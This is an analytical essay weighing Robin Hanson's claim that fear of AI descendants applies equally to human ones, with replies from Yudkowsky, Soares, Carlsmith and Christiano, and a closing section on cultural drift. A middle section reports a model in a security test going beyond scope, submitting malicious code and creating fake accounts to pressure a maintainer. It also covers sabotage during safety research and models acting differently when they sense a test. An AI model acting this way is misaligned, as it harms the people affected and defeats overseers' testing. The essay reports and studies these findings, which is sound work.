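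## Whether AI descendants differ from human ones

Hanson thinks people who fear AI hold it to a standard they would never apply to their own grandchildren. He believes the argument for AI doom *proves too much*, because if it were sound, it would also condemn our human descendants, a conclusion its supporters reject.

### How Hanson developed the charge

Hanson made an early version of this argument in his 2012 reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon. They had warned that a machine superior to us in science, manufacturing and persuasion might destroy us and the things we value unless someone programmed it to preserve those things. Hanson quoted the warning, replacing "machines" and "AI" with "descendants", and argued that the substitution changed very little. Power and values now change faster than they used to, so people live alongside younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. Parents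 have always tried to pass on their own values, with "modest success".

Muehlhauser and Salamon favoured AIs with a transparent design and a clearly defined utility function, and wanted the world to slow down until someone knew how to build them. Hanson called people who seek this much control over values "value totalitarians", though he conceded that their approach belonged among the options. He pointed out that it would work only if every team building AIs used good values, or if the first successful team stopped all the others.

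Hanson's substitution of children for machines works less well than he suggests, because the original warning contains the word "unless". With children in place of machines, it implies that children may wipe out their parents unless someone programs them not to, which hardly anyone believes. The LessWrong user who reposted Hanson's reply made the related objection that you could call a nuclear weapon our descendant, but that wouldn't be a reason to treat it like a child.

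In spring 2023, Hanson compared foom with ordinary generational change. In both, he wrote, powerful descendants with different values displace their predecessors. With foom, the descendants are machines, they change much faster, and a single AI takes over rather than a whole world of descendants. Readers told him they worried more about AIs because future humans would share far more of their values. Hanson complained that they could say little about why.

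In another Quillette essay that April, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he tried to separate the fear of AI from the fear of change. He accepted that endless change might take civilization somewhere we don't want to go, and that a central power that allowed only widely approved changes might be worth considering. But he thought AI wasn't the fundamental problem there.

Hanson states the charge most fully in his September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He asks us to divide all future creatures that change through training or selection into a small "us" and a big "them". We can't predict what they will want, and they will be stronger than we are. By the book's reasoning, he says, we should therefore expect them to kill us and should prevent them from existing. A small town could apply the same reasoning to the rest of its country.

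### Whether he describes the book fairly

Hanson reduces the book to two arguments. As he paraphrases the first, even if we know how a mind evolved or was trained, we know little about what it will want in new circumstances. We therefore can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful enough to kill us, and most of the things they could want would lead them to do so. The second is that happy or otherwise valuable states of mind are rare, so no process of selection or training is likely to produce them.

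Hanson's account of unpredictability is close to the book, which calls the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict" in a passage he quotes. But Yudkowsky and Soares think a mind's origin is evidence about its values. In the online supplement's *Human Values Are Contingent*, they say they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of the aliens we met cared about creatures unlike themselves. They think such care is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI that developed by predicting human text and solving artificial problems. They don't give every mind shaped by selection the same odds of being kind. If they did, their argument would apply to our grandchildren.

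Hanson's paraphrase also makes happiness more central to their argument than it is. They think a machine could feel joy if someone built it carefully, and in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* they say only that a superintelligent AI won't *necessarily* be conscious. They worry more that even a conscious AI probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Soares illustrates the danger with a parable about an AI that burns all life on Earth for fuel and then fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are very complex, because no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is there to watch them. The parable is awkward for Hanson, who told Mowshowitz that he would find a universe with many complex interacting parts interesting. Hanson thinks joy is probably common, but he gives no argument for this in the review.

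In a note added to the review, Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares regard value change among humans as minor, perhaps because they think culture matters little compared with DNA. The supplement doesn't support this. In it, they credit Christian universalism, the belief that all people are equal before God, with an important part in ending slavery, and say it is largely untested whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two without a universalist religion. They would also find it dystopian to lock civilization into 21st-century values.

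These passages correct Hanson's guess but also give his main charge some support. If people's concern for strangers depended on a particular religious history, future humans could lose it even without AI. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude only that it would be reckless to rush into building superintelligence. They don't explain why we shouldn't also worry about ordinary cultural change, given the same fragility.

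### Speed and concentration of power

Some people Hanson spoke to accepted his paraphrase but said AIs might change faster than other descendants. He replied that human culture should also change quickly, and he didn't see why clock time should matter. He would measure the rate of change against the events the creatures themselves experience.

Lantz paraphrases Aaronson as saying in the 2023 conversations that people can accept a change of 1% per generation, even if it eventually leads to a very different future. To illustrate the effect of speed with invented figures, suppose each generation loses a random 1% of what the previous one valued, and that a human generation lasts 25 years and an AI generation six months.

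| Generations | Original values that remain | Time for humans | Time for AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 250 years | 5 years |
| 100 | 37% | 2,500 years | 50 years |
| 500 | 0.7% | 12,500 years | 250 years |

Hanson is right that human and AI descendants would both eventually lose most of our values. But someone who lives eighty years could easily meet AIs that had lost most of her values, though she would never meet humans who had. Aaronson adds that an abrupt takeover gives us less opportunity to influence whatever replaces us. When Hanson told Mowshowitz that change wouldn't happen faster than we can adapt, Mowshowitz asked who "we" were. Hanson answered that he meant the dominant actors in the economy, who by then may well be AIs. The speed of change is therefore a good reason for people alive today to fear AI more than they fear their grandchildren, though it matters less to someone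 who cares only about the distant future.

Hanson concedes that a single dominant AI would be less likely than a world of AIs to respect the property of obsolete humans. But he puts the probability of foom at much less than 1%, because it requires several unlikely things to happen together. One project would have to find a way for an AI to improve itself that was far faster than existing methods, worked across many tasks, and was unavailable to anyone else. The AI would also have to become an agent with its own goals, and those goals would have to change radically without its owners noticing, even though they test it heavily.

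One critic replied that the AI's goals needn't change, since they could have been wrong from the start. It is also no longer unlikely that AIs will act as agents, because people increasingly use them for long tasks without supervision. The remaining claim is that one project could get that far ahead, which Hanson and Yudkowsky have debated since 2008.

Having many AIs might not protect us either. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about "othering" compared AIs to clever people, who could probably defeat everyone else but don't think of themselves as a group with common interests. Another commenter answered that unless many of the AIs are reliably on our side, we could fare much the same whether or not they act together.

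### Biology and the space of possible minds

Grace suggested to Hanson that AIs could have any values at all but humans couldn't, perhaps because they are a particular kind of biological creature. He answered that anthropology shows human values can be extremely varied. He took the same view in 2025, when people told him that human desires are much less pliable than those of AIs.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain how biology might matter even if culture has a large influence. They guess that our ancestors needed to predict what others in their group would do, and that each could use their own brain as a model of everybody else's. Natural selection never fully separated this modeling from the person's own feelings, so we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. Developers train AIs by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its performance.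 An AI trained this way doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about human pain from the outside, as it would learn about the weather.

They admit that this story is oversimplified, but it shows why the wide variation anthropologists have found in human values doesn't tell us whether AI values would vary more. Two societies can teach opposite rules about who deserves pity while both rely on their members' ability to feel it.

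Hanson sometimes treats the kind of mind as important. In the Quillette essay, he says that ems might remain cheaper than other AIs for many important tasks, which would weaken many fears for people who, like him, see ems as far more human. This is hard to reconcile with his 2012 claim that it doesn't matter much whether our descendants are machines or meat. The user who reposted the 2012 reply pointed out that ems avoid the problem of getting human values into a new mind because they already have those values.

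Another LessWrong reader thought Hanson underestimated the range of possible minds. The reader argued that a disagreement about whether to turn the Earth and its inhabitants into computing material would be a much bigger break with the past than human generations' disagreements about which god to worship or which enemies they may kill.

Aaronson was wary of arguments from the size of this space. He told Hanson that he didn't know what it meant to pick a random point in it, and that what matters is which values the AIs we are likely to build will have. Hanson then divided the space into a region where minds tend to reach similar opinions after enough experience, as Plato might come to find our world ordinary after ten years in it, and a region where they drift at random. He said that to believe in AI doom, you have to think that AIs would drift out of bounds but human descendants would not,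 whatever technology or culture they adopted. He doubted this, since AIs will start out in our world alongside us.

He also thinks it unfair to compare AIs of the very distant future with humans of today. Near-term AIs will be a lot like us, he says, and far-future humans may not be. This is a good point about how people picture the two, but the argument for AI doom requires only that AIs would become unlike us much sooner, or much more often, than humans would.

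### Killing the older generation

Hanson observed in 2023 that anyone who fears AIs more than future humans must think those humans are far less likely than AIs to kill the generations before them, even if culture changes much faster than it does now. He asked readers how sure they were of that.

In the Quillette essay, Hanson distinguishes two kinds of AI revolt. In the milder kind, AIs take only ownership of themselves. He expects AI wages to stay near the cost of running an AI, because people could easily make more of them, so owners would lose little by setting them free. He therefore advises against enslaving any AI that might resent it. In the "grabbier" kind, a coalition of AIs and their allies takes other property as well, and most humans may be killed or starve. He says such revolts have happened before and that humans could start one without AI.

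Humans have massacred one another, but rarely their parents' generation. One reader of the 2012 reply wrote that humans haven't typically had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. Working adults do have the ability, since they could overpower the retired in any country, and Hanson credits the law with restraining them. But the idea of killing their parents would also horrify most people, and he has no comparable reason to expect that horror in AIs unless training happens to produce it.

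Someone could accept descendants who forget everything she cares about and still object to being killed by them. Carlsmith uses this distinction in his reply to Hanson. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the values of future humans might drift until their world was worthless to us. He says this would raise again the problem of securing a good future, but not the problem of stopping AIs from killing everyone. Hanson's charge is therefore much stronger against the claim that a future with the wrong values would be worthless than against the claim that AIs would kill us.

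### Two accounts of inheritance

Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because companies build them to fill human roles. In Lantz's paraphrase, he says the best way to make an AI succeed as a product is to make it act as if it had our values, and that we raise children in much the same way, pressuring them to act as if they shared our values until eventually they do. The Quillette essay adds that AI companies and their customers roughly choose the values AIs act on and bear most of the losses from any mistakes, so they have good reason to test AIs in unusual situations and to watch for deception.

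Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the premise that companies will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that AIs will have values like ours. For example, a self-driving car can do a taxi driver's job without sharing the driver's desire to get home to family.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many different motives can produce the same good performance. In another answer in the online supplement, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours, approving looks from its owner, or most likely a mixture of many such things. Any of these would get the barn painted, but a much smarter AI with more options would behave very differently depending on which it had.

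Their main comparison is with evolution, which, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2009, never gave us a general desire for offspring. When sperm and egg banks let people have hundreds of offspring, few volunteered to donate. In an online poll, the authors asked whether people would pay $1 for a million children born the next year to carry one of their chromosomes each. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9% said no. The authors equate the offer with having 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a parent passes on only 23 to each child, so the offer was equivalent to about twice that many. They warn readers not to take the poll too seriously, because the respondents weren't a representative sample and may have distrusted the "shady superbeing" who made the offer.

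Sucralose satisfies the taste for sweetness without providing the energy that made the taste useful. According to the book, a powerful AI trained to be subservient might invent "its own sucralose version of subservience", which would satisfy the AI without serving anyone. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave Oreos and Doritos as further examples of foods that exploit a once useful taste.

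Commenters on Hanson's review disagreed about how predictable such outcomes are. Falk Lieder argued that the taste for sucralose was predictable, because an animal with a limited brain can check only a few features of its food, and something that shares those features with sugar will fool it. Developers could look for similar weaknesses in AIs and keep the AIs out of situations that trigger them. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries from natural selection alone. Lieder's method would help with the errors he describes, but a safe AI would also have to avoid surprises like the ones Grunewald lists.

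Another comment quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who thinks dog breeding is a better comparison than wild evolution. Breeders select for friendliness and usually stop dogs that attack people from reproducing. AI companies likewise decide which models to develop and release, and they want friendly ones. This comparison fits today's AIs better than the story about sperm banks, because companies select for helpfulness more deliberately than evolution selected for a desire to have children. But breeders judge a dog by its behaviour, and an AI, unlike any dog so far, might be clever enough to behave well only until it could escape control.

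Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that an AI becomes like us by learning from our writing. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they say that predicting many individuals takes different machinery from being one person. Just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, an AI might write convincingly about kindness without being kind.

### What current models appear to value

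Researchers have begun to study the values of *language models*, the AIs behind chatbots. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to label the values that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, expressed in about 308,000 conversations. The conversations came from a single week, and the researchers chose ones that called for more than plain facts. They found 3,307 distinct values, and the most common included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in about 28% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in about 3%, mostly when users wanted something unethical.

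This is roughly what Hanson would predict, since an employer might ask for the same qualities in a new receptionist. But Yudkowsky and Soares would predict it too, because they expect that training an AI to be friendly will produce friendly behaviour in ordinary conversation. Anthropic's own staff also conducted the study, and they couldn't determine from it whether Claude cared about honesty or had only learned to write as an honest assistant would.

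Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had deliberately given language models. They showed models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, asked which outcome in each pair the model preferred, and tested whether one utility function could explain the answers. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking. More capable models gave more consistent answers. Some of the rankings were disturbing, such as those that placed lives in some countries above lives in others, or an AI's wellbeing above that of some people.

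These results count against Hanson's claim that companies and customers roughly choose the values of AIs, since no company would have chosen those rankings. They are much weaker evidence that AI values are alien. Favouring some nationalities over others is a familiar human failing, and a model could have picked it up from human writing. The researchers also measured stated preferences, and the same model may act differently.

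An incident in July 2026 shows how large that difference can be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says the incident caused no real-world harm.

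Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute then replayed the situation in a simulation and reported the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026). The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications for this were invalid. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

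This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that an AI can understand a human concept without being guided by it. It is less clear that the model wanted anything alien. It was trying to complete its assigned task and may not have believed that the target was real. In four earlier incidents that Anthropic reviewed, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the internet. Mythos 5 had less excuse, because the researchers rejected its reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated.

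Hanson could reply that people also knowingly do harmful things, and that we deal with this by testing and monitoring them. The institute did discover the behaviour, and it no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

Other tests were more reassuring. UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7, two more of Anthropic's models, spontaneously tried to sabotage AI safety research. But Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6, and the institute couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they detected that they were being tested.

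### Why later generations may be different

Experiments on current models can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect AIs to behave fairly well now and to become very strange later. Hanson accepted Mowshowitz's summary of his view, that it is easy to get roughly good behaviour from near-future AIs but impossible to guarantee that they won't eventually change radically. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's friendly behaviour depends on a balance of forces inside the AI, which will shift as it becomes smarter and gains more control over its surroundings. Bad behaviour from current models is more of a problem for Hanson's forecast than for theirs, but he expects failures and thinks companies will correct them.

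None of these experiments followed a line of AIs that chose their successors' goals. Humans selected every model tested and could retrain or withdraw it. Once AIs design other AIs, the breeders in Boudry's comparison are no longer human. An AI might copy its goals into its successors more faithfully than any parent could, so that even a small error in the first generation would last. Or it might copy them carelessly, and good values in the first generation might be lost by the hundredth. We can't tell which will happen by studying the first generation.

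Hanson doubts that all our influence must come early, because there may be a long period in which people observe how AIs behave and reward what they like. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that many decades of work and unlimited retries would make the problem more solvable, but they don't think we will get unlimited retries. An AI that could overpower us might not let us correct it after the first serious mistake. If Hanson is right about the long period, AIs could resemble the children in his comparison, whose parents have years to notice what is going wrong.

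## What our ancestors' likely disapproval proves

Hanson often reminds people who dread strange descendants that they are their own ancestors' strange descendants. In 2023 Mowshowitz asked him whether he was confident that people who would vote against the future were wrong. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson said he wanted to bet against them, which isn't quite the same as being confident. He added that we are here because our ancestors didn't know how strange things would get and didn't coordinate to prevent it.

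The argument is an analogy. Our ancestors would have disliked our values, and we are glad they didn't stop us. We are in the same position with our descendants, so we shouldn't stop them.

Hanson's own statements are more cautious than that. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, his spring 2023 post on unaligned descendants, he writes that most people would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. If long-term change has been good on net, he says, widespread ignorance of the future is part of the reason. In Quillette that April, he grants that we have benefited from change so far but adds that "maybe we just got lucky." He rejects the view that civilization was a mistake and people should have stayed foragers, but he treats it as coherent.

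### Whether the ancients would object

Hanson gave Mowshowitz a list of what people from ancient times would hold against us. We have abandoned their gods and stopped honouring their family lines. We respect our elders less, talk back to authority, indulge ourselves, are more promiscuous, and put romance ahead of duty to family. Many of them would also be disturbed by how much we control and destroy nature.

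Mowshowitz thought the average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock and find a lot to value in our world, though people with strong religious beliefs might not. Hanson asked him to separate gains in power from changes in attitude, since almost anyone would welcome longer lives and better houses. Mowshowitz agreed that reactions to our attitudes would be more mixed. But he thought most people from the past would endorse most of those attitudes *on reflection*, meaning with full information and careful thought, and he gave our rejection of slavery as an example.

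Aaronson brought up Rebecca Goldstein's *Plato at the Googleplex*, a work of philosophy with invented dialogues in which Plato visits the present. As Aaronson described it, her Plato adopts modern views on race and the equality of women almost at once. Aaronson found that speed implausible, but he thought Plato might come to see our world as ordinary after a decade. He pointed out that people still read Plato's own dialogues after 2,500 years because they recognize the questions.

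People can come to find a place ordinary without approving of it. After ten years here, Plato might have changed his mind because he had heard better arguments, or because he had made friends and wanted to fit in. Hanson told Mowshowitz that people might grow to approve of most strange futures if they had time to adapt, even though they dislike abstract descriptions of them. If that kind of adaptation counts as approval, the ancients would approve of us, but they would also approve of many other worlds, including some we would call terrible.

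Full information would remove some objections more easily than others. In a 2018 LessWrong discussion, one participant imagined a caveman who is appalled that we have no caves or campfires, until he learns that houses give better shelter. But a son who thinks it shameful to leave his father in a care home isn't making a factual mistake that we could correct. Many people today have lived with modern attitudes to sex, family and authority all their lives, thought hard about them, and still reject them. It's hard to see why an ancient Egyptian would be easier to persuade.

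Even slavery is a less clear example than it seems. Aristotle, who defended slavery as natural, reports in the *Politics* that some people thought it existed only by convention and was therefore unjust. So he knew of an objection, and it didn't persuade him. Perhaps a better argument would have, or seeing how the descendants of slaves live now. Nobody can test this, and Mowshowitz's "mixed bag" is probably the safest guess.

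### Why our gladness is a poor test

Carlsmith's 2024 essay on "othering" discusses the analogy as part of Hanson's broader complaint that people fear AIs more than future humans mostly because they favor their own kind.

Some differences deserve fear, though Carlsmith accepts that people have a long history of mistaking "different" for "dangerous". If Bob likes to murder and you don't, and Bob is about to get a lot of power, you are right to want to restrain him. Carlsmith also notes that objections to racism and similar vices usually appeal to something the two sides share, such as being persons or being able to feel, so they don't commit anyone to welcoming difference as such. Everyone draws a line somewhere, for example by eating apples but not babies.

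Carlsmith grants that we are glad the Greeks didn't make us more Greek, but nearly any creature with values is glad that the process that created it didn't aim at different values. He imagines that by some horrible mistake we bring about a future full of beings who want as much suffering as possible. They would be glad that we didn't take more control, because more control would have meant less suffering, but nobody would accept their gratitude as evidence that we had done well.

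Carlsmith thinks we should ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made our values more Greek. The traditional answer is yes, because if we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he would come to agree, so preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. On this view, the Greeks did well to leave later generations free to reason, and we should do the same.

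Hanson can't easily give that answer, because he writes in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that reason has had only a modest influence on past changes in values and that he expects this to continue. Suppose he is right, and the Greeks would have been horrified by us even after full reflection. If we are in their position, we should expect to react the same way to our descendants. Following the Greeks' example would then mean permitting a future that we would reject even after full reflection. So the more Hanson stresses that our ancestors would disapprove of us, the worse his advice looks by our own values.

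A commenter on Hanson's 2025 review makes a similar point about car engines. Most ways of putting iron together don't make a good engine, so random changes to the blueprint will ruin it, but a knowledgeable engineer can still improve the design. Hanson could answer that cultural change isn't random, since selection weeds out what fails. But failing here means failing to spread, and on reflection people may care about much more than whether something spreads.

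Hanson could soften the problem in two ways, but each has a drawback. He could agree with Carlsmith, who suspects that the Greeks and even the foragers would be less horrified on reflection than Hanson thinks. The analogy would then regain some force, but it would support only changes that people would endorse on reflection. Or he could say that reason will matter more in future than it did in the past. Some of the people he talked to in 2023 said this, but he doubts it. If they are right, our ancestors are a poor guide to our situation. His 2025 review doesn't discuss what we would think of our changed descendants on reflection.

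### Whether later generations know better

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. Someone who holds it could trust later generations because they might know more about right and wrong, just as they will know more about chemistry. Lantz noticed that nobody in the conversations he paraphrased argued strongly for steady moral improvement. He suggests a thought experiment in which a time machine can drop you at a random date in history or a hundred years later. Most people today would presumably choose the later date, but they would be judging by today's values and probably also considering practical benefits such as better dentistry. Asking someone from the earlier date would be more informative.

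Aaronson came closest to realism when he told Hanson that the golden rule seems about as hard to vary as arithmetic. Hanson replied, as a social scientist, that love, law and laughter exist because they are useful, so he expects some version of them to last. Their usefulness is a reason to expect them to survive, but armies are useful too, so usefulness doesn't make whatever survives right.

Realism also doesn't support leaving things alone. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs, but only to AIs that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The essay illustrates the danger of getting ethics wrong with two theories about population. On the first, the best population has the most total welfare. On the second, an extra happy life is an improvement only if its welfare is above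 some threshold. A future that is ideal on the first theory could be full of lives below that threshold, which would make it actively bad on the second.

Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future guided by a compromise between reasonable theories would have less than a tenth of the value of one guided by the true theory, and that an unguided future would have less than a tenth of that. Together, these guesses imply that an unguided future, which is roughly what Hanson forecasts, would have less than 1% of the possible value. Carlsmith makes the related point that if reflection would reveal the moral truth and would also leave us horrified by our descendants, then their values really are horrifying.

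The essay does respond to people who fear that a morally correct future would seem alien. It argues that values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway, and that people could keep nearby space for current values while AIs use distant space for whatever is best. It also says that if you know you would want something were you wiser and more reflective, you already have a reason to bring it about. Anyone who accepts that principle should care a great deal about whether the answer to Carlsmith's test is yes or no.

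### What we might owe our descendants

Perhaps our descendants' own opinion of their lives should count for something, even if we would never share it. A father can be pleased that his daughter loves a job he finds dull. But their opinion can't settle the matter alone, because the beings who maximize suffering would be satisfied with their lives too. We would have to use some standard of our own to weigh it against other considerations.

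Hanson has also appealed to fairness. He told Grace that any descendants, human or AI, may forget what matters to us, and that our ancestors took the same risk in allowing us. But on his own account they never chose to take it, because they couldn't see what was coming or stop it. It's odd to owe someone for a favour they would have refused to do. Our ancestors also tried to shape their descendants by teaching their children, writing laws and building temples, though Carlsmith wonders how far the Greeks succeeded in making us Greek. A rule that treated all generations equally might let each one steer the next quite a lot through teaching and persuasion, provided it left the next one able to reconsider.

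It is also unclear who would be wronged. Diverting the boulder in Carlsmith's example brainwashes nobody, because the person the boulder would have created never exists. The user who reposted Hanson's 2012 reply had similarly argued that if choosing a friendly AI design over an unfriendly one counts as brainwashing the AI, or as cruelly preventing the other AI from existing, so does choosing the unfriendly one. The friendly design is probably much harder to build, but the user denies that this makes a moral difference.

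Our gratitude to the Greeks raises a related difficulty, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. Each person's conception depends on so many accidents that almost any change to history would have produced different people. I might be glad that my grandmother missed a train and met my grandfather on the platform, but that doesn't show that missing trains is generally good.

Carlsmith still feels uncomfortable about deciding what future people will value, and thinks Hanson is right to notice the discomfort. Hanson observed in 2012 that although we teach children values, we are often revolted by extreme brainwashing that leaves them too committed to question what they were taught. That revulsion is more about how people get their values than about which values they get. Carlsmith thinks the discomfort should deepen when we notice that the fragility argument can also be applied to other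 humans, as he does in his next essay.

The discomfort makes most sense as an objection to some methods of influencing future values. A mother can think her son's marriage is a disaster and still refuse to lock him in his room. Similarly, someone can expect value drift to end badly and still rule out some ways of preventing it. Carlsmith adds that preventing a worthless future doesn't require locking in our current opinions, because we can leave room for changes we would endorse on reflection. If he is right, the discomfort counts against the "value totalitarians" Hanson warned about in 2012, but not against every attempt to influence future values. This conclusion doesn't depend on what the Greeks would have thought of us.

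### Successors we could be happy with

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took a position between Hanson's and Yudkowsky's in a 2018 essay, "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" He calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its operators want. He disagreed with two views he had encountered. Many people felt that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they chose to do, while people who worked on alignment often told him that no unaligned AI could be a good successor.

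He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If an aligned future is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so on a simple calculation a good successor must be worth at least 0.9. He guessed that an unaligned AI's flourishing on its own terms might recover only 25% of the expected value that people lose by building it, though more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

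Christiano distinguished whether an AI deserves kindness from whether its goals deserve our support. It might be wrong to mistreat a conscious AI even if it would do nothing worthwhile with a galaxy. He worried that people would confuse these two questions, especially once companies could optimize AIs to seem sympathetic. Optimists compare AIs to our children, but he thought it just as accurate to compare them to corporations, such as an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of some strange analogue of profit. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 response, suggests that such pessimism often rests on a stereotyped image of the paperclip maximizer. The response relies partly on its author's Twitter poll, which is weak evidence.

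His case for trusting some unaligned AIs starts from the golden rule, that we should treat others as we would want to be treated. He would hesitate to wrong the people of Alpha Centauri for many of the same reasons he would hesitate to wrong people in another country. He would find the golden rule argument extremely compelling for an AI that came from exactly the same range of possible civilizations as we do.

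Christiano illustrates this with a plan he calls completely insane. Suppose we simulated the evolution of life on Earth until a civilization appeared that was slightly less mature than ours, then showed its members the real world and gave them control of it. If every civilization did this, each would give up its own planet and get another's, and he thinks that would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. Ruthless civilizations could exploit the arrangement by accepting a planet and never giving one up. So each civilization would first test its simulated successors, and hand over its planet only to those who would have done the same in its place. If only one in ten passed, finding a successor would take about ten times as much computing.

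The plan is useless as engineering, but it improves the test in the ancestor analogy. Hanson considers whether we are pleased with how things turned out for us. Christiano instead considers what policy a civilization would want everyone to follow if it couldn't tell whether it was handing over control or receiving it. The suffering-maximizers fail that test, however pleased they are with themselves. Today's AIs might fail it too, since they come from training on human data rather than evolution on a planet like ours. Christiano concedes that such differences make the real situation very confusing.

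One reader objected that any successor we would be happy with is aligned with us by definition. This is partly a dispute about what "aligned" means, because a kind successor may do a great deal of good without trying to do what we want. But the reader is right that we would be using our own values to choose that successor.

Christiano would still much rather build an aligned AI, even if he knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. With an aligned AI, people could keep thinking and hand over control later, but they couldn't take control back from an unaligned one. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* similarly hopes that people will learn to judge particular directions of value drift before they allow much of it. The commenter grants that the attempt might fail and permanently stifle the future, as Hanson fears a long reflection could, but thinks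 trying deserves more than ten years out of the next billion.

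## How culture can drift into maladaptation

Hanson himself has come to fear one kind of value drift. Since late 2023 he has argued that modern culture is becoming *maladaptive*, meaning that its norms increasingly harm the long-run survival and growth of the societies that hold them. He blames cultural drift, which is cultural change that selection no longer corrects.

### From falling fertility to a general theory

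Hanson came to this worry through birth rates. His university's list of interviews, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, includes a November 2022 podcast about why his host's generation isn't having children and an August 2023 discussion of a "global population crisis". The economics blog post *Declining fertility rates* (2023) quotes his calculation from that year that humanity would die out in 1,660 years if world population peaked at ten billion and women then averaged 1.4 children. He thought extinction unlikely. He worried more that a shrinking population would shrink the economy and halt innovation, and that people might find it hard to restart.

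At first Hanson treated the cause of falling fertility as a side question. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 213*, he says the forecast doesn't depend on any abstract theory, since we can see fertility falling and many of the social trends that push it down. But he wonders whether civilization has taken a random path or the fall has a more systematic cause.

Hanson's October 2023 post *What If Culture Is Unstable?* considers the possibility that cultures drift randomly. Small, poor farming societies compete closely with their neighbours, so they stay functional. Occasionally one drifts into habits that make it large and rich. Selection on it then weakens, but fashions keep changing its shared culture. Most possible cultures work badly, so a society that drifts among them will probably end up with a bad one and slowly collapse. Hanson thought this could explain the rise and fall of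 civilizations, with falling fertility as one symptom among many. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, simulated a simple version of this idea within a day or so.

Hanson wrote more than forty posts on culture in 2024, according to the list in *My Culture Posts*. His main statement of the theory is "Beware Cultural Drift", an essay that Quillette (2024) published in April. In May he published *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, which narrows the theory to the norms he thinks are most at risk. In *Our Big Oops*, from February 2025, he compares the conditions for healthy cultural evolution three centuries ago with those today.

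### Why norms are harder to improve than technology

Hanson doesn't dispute that innovation in technology and business is faster than ever. A fisherman can see which neighbour catches the most for the time she puts in, and copy her nets. If they are worse than his own, he loses only a few days' catch. Many people can experiment like this at once, and good methods spread without any society having to fail.

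People can't test changes to shared norms so easily. Suppose a couple wants to marry at twenty in a society where employers, landlords and friends expect people to marry at thirty. The couple will face difficulties because they are different, and nobody can learn from those difficulties how early marriage would work if everyone practised it. Hanson argues in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* that when all members of a culture are under pressure to behave alike, only selection among whole cultures can improve the behaviour. This requires many cultures, separate enough to keep different norms, with some dying out and new ones appearing.

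People also find it hard to tell which norms lead to success. Hanson thinks they often copy most of what high-status people do instead. In *Culture-Oriented History*, he warns that this goes wrong when a society's markers of status become maladaptive. For example, rich parents who have fewer children can raise each child's status by spending more on them. If everyone else imitates their small families, the population shrinks.

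Hanson compares shared norms to the features that define a biological species. Thicker fur can spread among foxes one fox at a time, but a feature that every fox must share is much harder to change. Hanson thinks such features improve mainly when some species outlast others, so evolution should go faster with many small species than with a few large ones. In Quillette, he points out that between 85% and 95% of species of visible size live inland, where each has a smaller habitat than an ocean species. Inland species have been especially innovative, and their descendants have often colonized other habitats, even though a useful trait can't easily pass from one species to another. Land differs from the sea in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

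Companies provide better data on how cultures decay. Half of new firms die within five years, and a company stays on the Fortune 500 list for about fifteen years on average. Managers have good reason to maintain a healthy corporate culture and can fire people who damage it, yet two in three attempts to change a firm's culture fail. Hanson says that a typical firm's culture improves for a while and then decays until the firm isn't worth saving. Firms as a group still become more productive, because good firms grow and others imitate them, while bad firms close.

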